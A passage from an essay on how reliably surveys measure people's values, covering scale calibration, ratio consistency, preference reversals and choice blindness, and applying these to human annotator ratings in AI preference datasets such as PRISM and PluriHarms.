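The tone works as a calibration question only because people rate it on the same scale as the drink. If a supertaster and a nontaster instead rated grey circles on a separate scale of darkness, they might give identical answers, and the correction would then leave their taste ratings unchanged. Benjamin and colleagues' visual questions could miss a similar difference in life satisfaction if people have different ideas of the highest level possible. A suitable standard for values is hard to find. We could ask people to compare saving birds with repairing a playground, but someone who cares more than most about the birds may also care more about the playground.

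### What people mean by 0 and 10

If Plant is right, people should choose the ends of a scale in the same way. In a pilot for the Happier Lives Institute, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, asked 128 people in the UK what they had meant by the ends of a life satisfaction scale. The two most common answers were:

| | Meaning of 10 | Meaning of 0 |
|---|---|---|
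| The most or least satisfied any human could possibly be | 34% | 48% |
| The most or least satisfied they personally could become | 42% | 34% |

Only 70% of respondents chose the same kind of limit for both ends, so not everyone had settled on one meaning, though some may never have thought about the ends before the survey. The groups that chose the two most common meanings had similar average life satisfaction, but the sample was too small to show whether the choice affects ratings.

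The researchers also asked pilot participants what height, income and number of friends would count as a 0, a 5 and a 10. The answers varied a lot, but they did not seem to depend on the participant's own height, income or number of friends. This is mildly reassuring, because differences in scale use that are unrelated to people's circumstances mostly average out when we compare groups. The researchers say they would need a much larger sample to estimate how comparable the ratings are.

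The evidence on equal steps was mixed. When shown several ways of using the scale, 56% of people said they used equal steps. The average heights for 0, 5 and 10 were about 138, 169 and 197 centimetres, which are almost evenly spaced. The average incomes were about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000, so the top half of the income scale covered about seven times as much money as the bottom half. However, a few very large answers raised the last figure. Kaiser, who also worked on the pilot, used similar tests in his later study with Lepinteur.

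The pilot's last topic was the neutral point, the level at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing. Suppose one programme raises 100 people from level 6 to level 8 for a year, a gain of 200 points, and another gives 100 people at level 6 an extra year of life. The extra year is worth 600 points if the neutral point is 0, which makes the second programme better, but only 100 points if the neutral point is 5, which makes the first better.

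People's answers depended on how the researchers asked. On average, people said they would be equally satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.3, but that life would stop being worth living only at 1.3. The researchers are unsure whether 1.3 is a valid estimate, because people may value their lives for reasons other than satisfaction, or feel that it is wrong to call a life not worth living.

People who rated their life satisfaction one point higher placed the balance point between satisfied and dissatisfied 0.19 points higher on average. If everyone has the same balance point in mind and the difference comes entirely from shifts in how people use the scale, unrelated to how satisfied they are, then these shifts account for 19% of the variance in life satisfaction ratings. That is close to the roughly 20% implied by the calibration questions, but people may also have placed the balance point near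 the rating they had already given themselves.

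## Ratio and trade-off answers that contradict one another

Good calibration questions are hard to find for values, but researchers can also look for errors by checking a person's answers against each other. If someone thinks that A is x times as valuable as B, and that B is y times as valuable as C, then A should be xy times as valuable as C:

(v_A / v_B) × (v_B / v_C) = v_A / v_C

Someone who says that a park is worth 3 libraries and a library is worth 5 bus shelters should also say that a park is worth 15 bus shelters. If they say 6, at least one of the three answers is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which one.

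Wrong answers can also pass the consistency test. Suppose someone reports the square root of every ratio. If A is worth 100 times as much as B, and B is worth 100 times as much as C, they will report both ratios as 10. The true ratio between A and C is 10,000, which they will report as 100. Since 10 × 10 = 100, the answers agree, even though the last one is a hundred times too small. The same happens with any other power, so consistent answers may still compress large differences.

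### Six researchers and 15 documents

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) describes an experiment he ran for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which encourages people to estimate how valuable projects are. Six researchers from the effective altruism movement, who judge value as part of their work, each spent one to two hours comparing 15 documents. These ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

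An app showed them two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. It chose the pairs by merge sort, which orders a list by merging short ordered lists into longer ones. For 15 documents, this takes at most 45 comparisons out of 105 possible pairs. Fourteen well-chosen ratios would fix the relative value of every document, so the extra answers can be used to check whether the ratios are consistent.

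Misha Yagudin's answers failed a consistency check. He judged document M to be 2 times as valuable as L, L to be 100 times as valuable as K, and K to be 2 times as valuable as J. These answers imply that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but he said 33 when he compared the two directly. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but for one pair of documents, some of his comparisons implied a 10-fold difference in value and others implied a 50,000-fold difference (10,000 × 1 × 5).

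The app could not detect contradictions in how a person ordered the documents, because it used merge sort, which skips comparisons that earlier answers have settled. Once a person has put A above B and B above C, they get no chance to put C above A. The six researchers' orderings were fairly similar, but agreement between people does not show how often each of them would have contradicted their own ordering.

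The researchers also disagreed about how widely the documents differed in value. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so his top document was worth about 126,000 times as much as his bottom one. Leech's covered 12.6, a factor of about 4 trillion. A wide range makes it harder to combine one person's answers with another's, but it is not a contradiction. One reader of Sempere's post defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a short wiki entry and the book *Superintelligence*, arguing that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered a topic 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. But multiplying these guesses also multiplies their errors. If each of the three is ten times too high, the product is a thousand times too high.

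Some participants were unsure what the app meant by "value". It could mean everything that followed from a document, or only the difference it made compared with a world where nobody wrote it. If someone else would soon have published Shannon's theory, his paper is worth far more in the first sense than in the second. A person who switched between these meanings could give contradictory answers without misjudging anything.

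Participants were also short of time. One commenter, apparently a participant, said they had little intuition for how much difference a document had made unless they thought about it at length, because so much depends on whether it led to a few specific events. The commenter admitted that this might be an excuse for poor answers. Sempere agrees that people would probably have been more consistent with more time. The app also made it hard to change earlier answers.

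Sempere's examples show that careful people can contradict themselves by a factor of 12 or even 5,000, but not how often they do. He did not calculate how inconsistent each person was overall.

### Repairing a contradictory chain

To get a single value from conflicting answers, Sempere multiplied the ratios along each path between two documents and took the geometric mean of the results. If Yagudin's answers contain only the two paths described above, M is worth about 115 times as much as J (√(400 × 33)).

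Another commenter suggested least squares on logarithms. This method places the documents on a logarithmic scale so that the squared differences between their positions and the stated ratios add up to as little as possible. In base 10, Yagudin's three steps have logarithms of 0.301, 2 and 0.301, which add up to 2.602. The logarithm of his direct answer is 1.519, so the mismatch is 1.083. Least squares divides it equally among the four answers, and each moves by

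1.083 / 4 ≈ 0.271

which is a factor of about 1.87. The three steps shrink by this factor and the direct answer grows by it.

| Comparison | Yagudin's answer | After least squares |
|---|---|---|
| M and L | 2 | 1.07 |
| L and K | 100 | 54 |
| K and J | 2 | 1.07 |
| M and J | 33 | 62 |

The two methods give 115 and 62 because they make different assumptions about the errors. Suppose every answer has an independent error with variance σ² on the logarithmic scale. The chain combines three answers, so its variance is 3σ², while the direct answer's is σ². Least squares therefore gives the direct answer three times as much weight:

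(2.602 + 3 × 1.519) / 4 ≈ 1.79, and 10^1.79 ≈ 62

Weighting the two paths by the inverse of their variances reduces the variance to 0.75σ². The geometric mean in Sempere's estimate weights them equally, which gives a variance of (3σ² + σ²)/4 = σ². Under these assumptions, the three extra answers make the estimate no more precise than the direct answer alone.

The geometric mean makes sense if Yagudin was certain about the two small steps and equally unsure about the 100 and the 33. The direct answer then implies that L is worth 33/4, or 8.25, times as much as K. The geometric mean of 8.25 and 100 is about 28.7, and multiplying by 4 gives 115. This may be closer to the truth, since it is probably easier to judge that one document is twice as good as another than a hundred times as good.

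Both methods also assume that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If people tend to understate large ratios, 33 is too low and the real figure may be closer to 400. But if Yagudin wrote 2 when he meant "somewhat better", the chain's result is too high, and replacing each 2 with 1.2 lowers it to 144. We need evidence about whether people's errors tend to be too high or too low before we can choose a method.

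### Three ways to compare illnesses

Studies of health provide some of this evidence. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, asked 20 people, mostly students, to judge in three ways how bad it is to be blind, deaf or both. On the analogue scale, they rated conditions from 0 (no impairment) to 100 (blind and deaf). For magnitude estimation, they said how many times as bad one condition was as a milder one. For the person trade-off, they said how many people would have to be cured of the milder condition to do as much good as curing 10 people of the worse one.

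The table converts the average answers into disutilities, where 0 is no impairment and 1 is being both blind and deaf.

| Condition | Analogue scale | Person trade-off | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Deaf | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Blind in one eye | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Deaf in one ear | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

All three formats put the conditions in the same order, but they differ greatly in how much worse one condition is than another. Taken at face value, the analogue scale answers imply that being blind and deaf is about 1.3 times as bad as being blind, while the magnitude estimation answers imply that it is about 6 times as bad.

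Part of the gap seems to come from which condition a question uses as its standard. In a second experiment, Baron and colleagues also asked the person trade-off in reverse, fixing the number of people cured of the milder condition, and the average disutility rose from 0.35 to 0.40. They suggest that people give too high a number to whichever condition they are judging. Numbers above the standard have no upper limit, while people may avoid going too close to zero.

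The magnitude estimates also failed the multiplication test. On average, people rated blindness in one eye 0.138 times as bad as blindness, and blindness 0.174 times as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplying these implies that blindness in one eye is 0.024 times as bad as being blind and deaf, but the direct comparison gave 0.106, more than four times as high. The person trade-off answers were less inconsistent, with 0.12 from multiplying and 0.24 from the direct comparison.

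In both formats, the direct comparison was less extreme than the chain, as it was for Yagudin. This fits with people understating large ratios, in which case both 62 and 115 would be too low for his documents. Baron and colleagues point out that the error could instead be in the intermediate answers.

Earlier researchers attributed contradictions in person trade-offs to concerns about fairness. People might want to give everyone an equal chance of treatment, or to help the worst-off first, and either wish would make them pay less attention to how much worse one condition is than another. But the same contradiction appeared in magnitude estimates, which involve no patients competing for treatment. Baron and colleagues think it more likely that people start from one condition and adjust too little for the next.

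The analogue scale failed a different check. Before using it, people answered a question about differences, and 19 of the 20 gave the same answer. According to Baron and colleagues, this answer meant that going from blindness to being blind and deaf is worse than going from no impairment to blindness. Blindness should then be rated below 50, but 19 of the 20 rated it at 50 or above. The questionnaire reproduced in their paper instead asks whether becoming deaf is worse for a blind person or for someone with no impairment. If it is worse for the blind person, the ratings for blindness and deafness should add up to less than 100. The average ratings were 75 and 73, so people contradicted themselves on either reading.

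The second experiment also applied the multiplication test to the analogue scale, and on average the people interviewed passed. They rated blindness in one eye 0.39 times as bad as blindness, and blindness 0.59 times as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplying these gives 0.23, which matches their average answer when they compared blindness in one eye directly with being blind and deaf. But only 15% of people were perfectly consistent, and the 0.59 is probably too high. Baron and colleagues suspect that high ratings for the middle conditions make the test easier to pass, because they leave more room on the scale for the milder conditions.

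### Trade-offs that change with the price

People can also trade one good for another at different rates in different questions. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, asked 53 people to imagine buying a CD player or a television and to say how much more they would pay at a closer shop. The table shows how much their answers imply they would pay to avoid an hour of travel.

| Time saved | CD player priced at $90 | Television priced at $270 |
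|---|---|---|
| One hour | $15.68 | $29.44 |
| Half an hour | $21.63 | $38.86 |

People valued an hour in the car at nearly twice as much when they were buying the television, although the hour was just as long. They seem to have judged the extra cost as a proportion of the price. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in a well-known experiment. Most people would make a 20-minute drive to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but few would do it to save $5 on a $125 jacket.

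The rate also depended on how much time was saved. People would pay about $10.80 to save half an hour on the trip for the CD player and $15.68 to save a full hour. Doubling the time saved therefore multiplied the amount they would pay by only about 1.45, an elasticity of 0.54.

In another experiment, people rated four purchases on each screen. Baron varied the first two to change the range of prices and travel times, and kept the other two the same. When the prices were close together and the times far apart, people rated the cheaper of the two unchanged purchases 0.30 points higher on a nine-point scale. When the prices were far apart and the times close together, they rated the nearer one 0.34 points higher. Range-frequency theory predicts this kind of effect, because a $20 saving is a smaller share of a wide price range than of a narrow one.

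The effect disappeared when people compared two purchases directly instead of rating each one. Baron had found almost no range effects in an earlier study with Jane Beattie and could not fully explain why the results differed. He concluded that rating whole options is an unreliable way to measure trade-offs, and that questions should state both ends of each difference they ask people to compare.

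### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Sempere's app prevented people from contradicting their own ordering, but they can easily do so when they answer in two formats. The classic demonstration comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
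|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The P bet has a high probability of a small win, and the $ bet has a lower probability of a large one. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Many chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, a pattern now known as preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet.

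Two further experiments used buying prices and real money. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

| Experiment | Chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet but priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary selling prices | 83% of P-bet choices | 6% of $-bet choices |
| Imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, with real payments | 56% | 11% |

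If the reversals had been random mistakes, they should have been about equally common in both directions. People also weren't indifferent between the bets, since in the first experiment they felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the ones they stuck to.

The experiment with real payments had only 14 participants, but it gave them good reason to answer carefully. A roulette wheel produced an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the participant's stated price, he sold the bet for the amount offered; otherwise he played it. He therefore did best by stating exactly what the bet was worth to him. Each man also answered every question three times, and only the last answer counted. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals in Las Vegas too, including for bets that lose money on average, in *Response-induced reversals of preference in gambling*.

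Their main explanation is that people naming a price start with the amount they could win, because a price is also a sum of money, and then reduce it too little to allow for the odds and the possible loss. This hardly matters for the P bet, which is almost certain to pay out, but it makes the price of the $ bet much too high. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences them less.

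The experiment with buying prices, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The more the $ bet's prize exceeded the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55). The relative size of the prizes had no connection with which bet people chose (−0.03). Choices depended strongly on how much more people could lose on the $ bet (0.82), but prices did not.

Someone who used only the prices would therefore conclude that people prefer the $ bet, and someone who used only the choices would often conclude the opposite. Pooling the two kinds of answer and treating the disagreement as noise would not solve the problem, because the errors in the prices are mostly in one direction.

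### Whether resolved answers are better or only tidier

Decision analysts, who help people make complicated choices, point out contradictions in a person's answers and ask the person to think again. Keeney and Raiffa argue that this usually works because people are unsure enough about some of their answers to change them without going against any strong feeling.

Baron and colleagues interviewed 22 people, explained how their answers failed the multiplication test and the check on differences, and asked whether they could make the answers consistent while still giving their true opinions. Nearly everyone was willing to try. Contradictions in multiplication fell by about three-quarters on the analogue scale and by more than half in the person trade-off.

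People could make their answers more consistent by adjusting the arithmetic, without reporting their values any more accurately. Baron and colleagues therefore tested whether answers in the two formats moved closer together, as they should if both are distorted reports of the same underlying values. The average disagreement between the formats fell by about a fifth, from 0.187 to 0.151. The only change that significantly predicted this improvement was a fall in the ratings on the analogue scale, which were probably too high to begin with; greater consistency in multiplication did not predict it. The interviews therefore provide modest evidence that checking differences improves answers, but no evidence that checking multiplication does more than make them more consistent.

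A third experiment, with 60 students, gives a little more support to the multiplication test. Some students checked their ratings, some checked their magnitude estimates, and a control group checked neither. All the students then answered new questions in both formats. Those who had started with paralysis moved on to blindness and deafness, and the others did the reverse. The table shows the average inconsistency, where 0 means perfectly consistent.

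| | Analogue scale, before | Analogue scale, after | Magnitude estimation, before | Magnitude estimation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked their ratings | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Checked their magnitude estimates | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Checked neither | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The training carried over to new conditions and, more weakly, to the format the students had not checked. Baron and colleagues say they do not know whether the students learned to express their values more accurately or only to multiply in their heads before answering.

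Baron also tested whether people would accept a correction if they were free to ignore it. 58 people compared sets of three health conditions, such as a splint on a finger, a hand or an arm. They later saw their answers again, sometimes next to a consistent version. Baron made the consistent version by multiplying or dividing each of the three answers by the cube root of the mismatch, which is the same adjustment that least squares on logarithms gives. For Yagudin's four answers, the equivalent is the fourth root.

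| Typical mismatch between direct answer and chain | Time trade-off | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, given one at a time | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
| All three answers shown together | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Shown together with a suggested correction | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |

Much of the improvement came without any suggestion, either because people could see their three answers side by side or because they were answering for a second time.

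In his other experiment on contradictions, Baron made people resolve them before they could continue. The right answer is fairly clear in one case, since 50 weeks of nausea should be half as bad as 100 weeks if every week counts equally. When people compared each period with a worse condition, their answers made 50 weeks 0.526 times as bad as 100 weeks at first, and 0.505 times as bad after they had resolved the contradiction.

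Most of this apparent gain in accuracy was bound to happen. Once the answers are consistent, the figure has to match the person's direct comparison of 50 weeks with 100, which people had already put at almost exactly 0.5. A computer that spread the correction equally over the three answers would have brought the figure to about 0.51. People changed their answers more when the correction increased their sensitivity to time or probability than when it reduced it, but they may have had larger errors to correct in those cases.

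Lichtenstein and Slovic put much more pressure on people to be consistent. They interviewed 11 of the 14 men who had played for real money. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after hearing how someone could exploit them. Two refused to change any, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt.

In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student priced a $ bet at 550 points and a P bet at 400, but always chose the P bet. Lichtenstein showed him that she could sell him the $ bet for 550 points, swap it for the P bet he preferred, and buy that back for 401. She would then own both bets again, with a profit of 149 points, and could repeat this "money pump" for as long as he kept to his answers. The student saw the problem but did not think the $ bet was worth less than 400. He said he would be lowering its price "just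 to make myself look rational".

The student's explanation of his price shows where it went wrong. The $ bet gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 in 36 of losing 150. He said that he had a one-third chance of winning and that 550 was about a third of the prize, which leaves out the possible loss. The bet's average result is

(11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36 ≈ 385 points

If he wanted the price to reflect the average result, correcting this mistake would have lowered it below 400 and removed the contradiction. The money pump showed him that his answers conflicted, but it gave him no reason to think the price was the answer he should change.

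## What respondents do not notice about their own answers

The student who priced a bet at 550 points could explain how he reached that figure, and his explanation fitted the number. People often explain their judgements less accurately. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose from four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and they instead described differences they believed they had seen.

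Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. When people give a reason, they often rely on a theory of what would sensibly influence such a choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, note that these reasons are accurate when the theory is correct. A person who returns a pair of stockings and blames the hole in the heel is probably right. Reasons are inaccurate when the real influence is one few people would think of, such as the order in which the pairs were laid out.

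Surveys contain many influences like that. People who had first considered paying $400 to save seabirds offered about seven times as much as people who had first considered $5, but probably few in the $400 group would have given that figure as their reason. The stockings are an extreme case, because the pairs were identical and people had no good reason to prefer one. The experiment does not show that position would have outweighed a real difference in quality.

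### Defending a choice one did not make

People can give reasons for a choice they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, secretly swapped some of the choices, and asked people to explain them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. In a later study, researchers reversed people's answers to questions about moral and political issues. People noticed between a third and half of the reversals, and some defended the opposite of their original position.

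Wu tried the same trick on people doing the work of AI annotators. Fifty people recruited online read two AI responses to a prompt, picked the better one, and justified their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the new page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One person had picked an explanation of how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. That person was then shown the rejected response, which was muddled and called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

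The detection rates suggest that people notice more when they already held the view. Respondents had probably thought about the moral questions before, but the AI responses were new to them. The comparison is loose because the studies also differed in other ways.

Some people knew more than they said at the time. Only 11 of Wu's 50 participants objected to a swap, but another nine described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the written justifications also fitted the original choice better than the response they were shown. These people may have half-remembered what they picked, or noticed the swap and assumed that the website was right.

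In ordinary annotation, developers record a choice when the annotator makes it, and nobody swaps it afterwards, so the dataset holds the original answer. Wu overstates the problem for this kind of data when he or she argues that it ends up equally corrupted whether people fail to notice a swap or notice and keep quiet. The experiment does show that a confident justification written later is poor evidence that the recorded choice was the person's own. Annotators asked to review their old answers could therefore approve mistakes.

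Such a review could also change what people want. According to Wu, when earlier studies secretly swapped the face a person had chosen for another, the swap influenced that person's later choices. When people's political answers were secretly reversed, the way they intended to vote shifted too.

### How much people know about their own use of a scale

None of these experiments asked people how they turn a feeling into a number, but a few studies of life satisfaction did. Kaiser and Lepinteur found the same unevenness in the steps of people's scales whether they used people's own descriptions or a comparison that did not rely on them. So people may have a fair idea of how even their steps are, at least on average. They may know less about the ends of the scale, since some people in the Happier Lives Institute's pilot chose different kinds of limit for 0 and 10.

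This evidence is thin, and it concerns people's ratings of their own lives. It does not show whether someone who rates saving 2,000 birds a 6 and saving 200,000 birds an 8 knows that they have given a hundredfold difference only two points. They might see it as soon as someone pointed it out. Nearly everyone Baron and colleagues interviewed was willing to revise contradictory answers after hearing what was wrong, which suggests that most had not noticed the problem themselves.

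### Stated priorities and what people reward

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test of self-knowledge using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. They compared what people said they cared about with what those people rewarded with high ratings. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities of AI responses were to them. Each then held about six conversations. At the start of each one, up to four AI models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people.

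They worked out what people rewarded by comparing the answers that each person rated in the same conversation. If someone usually gives higher ratings to the longer answers, length has a positive weight for that person. The question is whether the weight on a quality is larger for people who say it matters more to them:

weight of quality k for person i = β_k + γ_k × S_ik

Here S_ik is how important the person says the quality is, compared with their other priorities. β_k is the weight for someone with an average stated priority, and γ_k is how much the weight grows as the stated priority rises. If γ_k is zero, knowing a person's stated priority does not help predict what they reward.

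To calculate this, the researchers needed a score for how factual or safe each answer was. They tried three kinds of score, and the result depended on which one they used.

| How the researchers scored a quality | Average γ, in rating points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text, chosen to match the quality | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| A mix of 12 text features, weighted to match people's perceptions | 0.33 | 0.14 |
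| Other participants' opinion of the AI model that wrote the answer | 0.85 | 0.23 |

People seem not to know what they reward when their ratings are analyzed using text features alone, but their stated priorities fit their ratings when the analysis includes other people's perceptions. The fit was specific to each quality. When Chen and colleagues used only perceptions and paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06.

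The text features were poor measures of the qualities. The researchers compared each feature with participants' judgement of the answer they had liked best. In this table, 0 means no link.

| Quality | Average stated importance | Text feature | Link with perceived quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words | 0.01 |
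| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | Few defects, such as text that breaks off | 0.09 |
| Safe | 80.5 | Phrases that express caution | −0.01 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases that introduce a viewpoint | 0.08 |

Someone who says they value facts but ignores how many numbers an answer contains has not misjudged themselves, because an answer can be full of numbers and still be wrong.

The survey also did not ask participants how much they cared about length, the feature with the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.56 more points on average. Some participants mentioned length in written comments. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their stated relative priorities among the seven qualities in the analysis did not detectably predict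 this weight. So these participants knew something about their own taste that the survey had not asked about. The method for spotting such comments caught only about a fifth of them, so the exact size of the link between the comments and the weight on length is uncertain.

A third reason for a poor match is that people want different things in different conversations. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in others. A single statement of priorities cannot describe these differences, even if the person knows their own preferences well.

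Some of the mismatch may still come from poor self-knowledge. People perceived longer answers as more factual. Longer answers may contain more facts, but their length could also have made them seem more factual without people noticing. Someone could then sincerely report that they value facts while still rewarding padding.

The reasons people gave for their choices do not establish whether they knew what had influenced them. After each conversation, participants rated how factual, safe or creative their favourite answer was, and how much each quality had influenced their choice. The two sets of ratings were closely linked, but the stated reasons had almost no connection with the measured features of the text. We would expect this pattern if people report their perceptions accurately, but also if, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, they like an answer for a reason they don't notice, call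 it informative, and then say they chose it for being informative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that participants answered both questions together, in similar words, after making their choice.

The good match with other people's perceptions also calls for some caution. An opinion averaged over many participants is less noisy than a feature of a single answer, and that alone would make it match better. Even 0.85 points is small compared with the effect of length.

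These results describe people on average, and we cannot use them to tell a particular person that they misjudge themselves. The researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated that person's weights from each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. Their models indicate that people differ in stable ways, but about six conversations are too few to measure one person's taste.

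### No opinion, or one made up on the spot

Comparing priorities with ratings assumes that people have underlying preferences to discover. The political scientist Philip Converse questioned this in 1964. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, he found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related, and that on some issues many people answered almost at random. People may give such answers, known as non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The pattern of answers changes a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know".

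The psychologist Paul Slovic suggested in 1995 that people may build a preference when someone asks for it, out of whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate. The wording shifts their answers in a predictable direction. A constructed preference can therefore hold some information about values, because it shows which considerations a person responds to once they think of them.

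Researchers can partly tell these cases apart, and separate them from misreports of a value that the person does hold, by asking again.

| | The same question, weeks later | The same question in other words |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answer changes at random | Answer changes at random |
| Constructed preference | Similar answer if the context is similar | Answer shifts in a predictable direction |
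| Misreport of a held value | Similar answer | Answer may shift in a predictable direction |

Repeating a survey is a good way to expose non-attitudes, but it cannot expose a consistent misreport. A person who turns every thousandfold difference in importance into two points on the rating scale will give the same ratings each month and look perfectly reliable. Repetition also misses differences in how people understand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own meaning consistently for years.

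Rewording a question does not distinguish constructed preferences from misreported ones very well, as preference reversals show. Ghafouri and colleagues cite these reversals as evidence that people construct preferences. But if people start from the size of the prize and adjust too little when they name a price, as Lichtenstein and Slovic thought, they could also have a settled preference and misreport it. Misreporting is the simpler explanation when one rule converts all the answers in one format into answers in another, as a single curve roughly converted punishment ratings into dollars. If no rule works, people may be weighing different things each time.

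### Similar questions with different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests to AI systems. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children). They wanted to study disagreement between people, which they regard as a sign of different values rather than noise. Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether each annotator's own answers are consistent with one another.

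Researchers searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures include many pairs whose two items a thoughtful person could rate differently.

In PRISM, almost all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, people had rated two different responses to the same prompt, and one may have been better. The published figures do not show how many of the 683 pairs had identical responses, so we cannot work out how often people contradicted themselves about the same text. The appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, but most of these pairs are probably different models' answers to the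 same prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations contain up to about 48,000 such pairs, and people were supposed to rate those answers differently.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar ones. They judged that in three pairs, both prompts were the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other. The counts in this table follow from the percentages in their appendix.

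| Pairs of ratings more than 15 points apart | Number |
|---|---|
| Equivalent prompts | 82 |
| Unequal prompts, with the more harmful one rated lower | 31 |
| Unequal prompts, with the more harmful one rated higher | 106 |

The 106 ratings in the last row are what the researchers themselves expected from a consistent person, but the 35.7% includes them. Without them, the share falls to 113 of 673, or about 17%. (The remaining 21 of the 240 pairs were presumably exactly 15 points apart.)

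Some of the prompts treated as equivalent are arguably different. In one pair, both prompts ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but the first mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions suppressing automatic shutdown. People rated the first 15 points higher on average, and they may have had a reason. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0, which is much harder to defend.

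The clearest contradictions are 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave different ratings to the same response from the same model. One annotator rated an AI's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misunderstandings of the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

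Their method partly determined this result. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they could think of no reason to prefer a high or a low rating for that kind of exchange, which helps explain why every case involving greetings and thanks ended up in this category. The ratings could also have depended on the other responses shown. Participants in PRISM saw several responses at a time, and range-frequency theory predicts that the same greeting will get a high rating next to worse ones and a low rating next to better ones. In that case, the annotator might have consistently preferred some greetings to others without a fixed idea of what a 50 meant.

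### Whether inconsistent annotators are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these contradictions do not average out. They point out that the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, and they report that removing the inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Their appendix supports a smaller number. For each prompt, they repeatedly picked five annotators at random and recorded whether the majority rated it as harmful, using 50 as the cut-off. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they picked only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they picked only from the inconsistent half. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to add two comparisons together, only one of which removes inconsistent annotators.

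Chance could also explain some of the 17 changed verdicts. Five people can easily split three to two on a borderline prompt, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Removing half of the annotators at random would show how many verdicts change by chance.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger concern. It does not come from repeated questions, or from the seven pairs. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated

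inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

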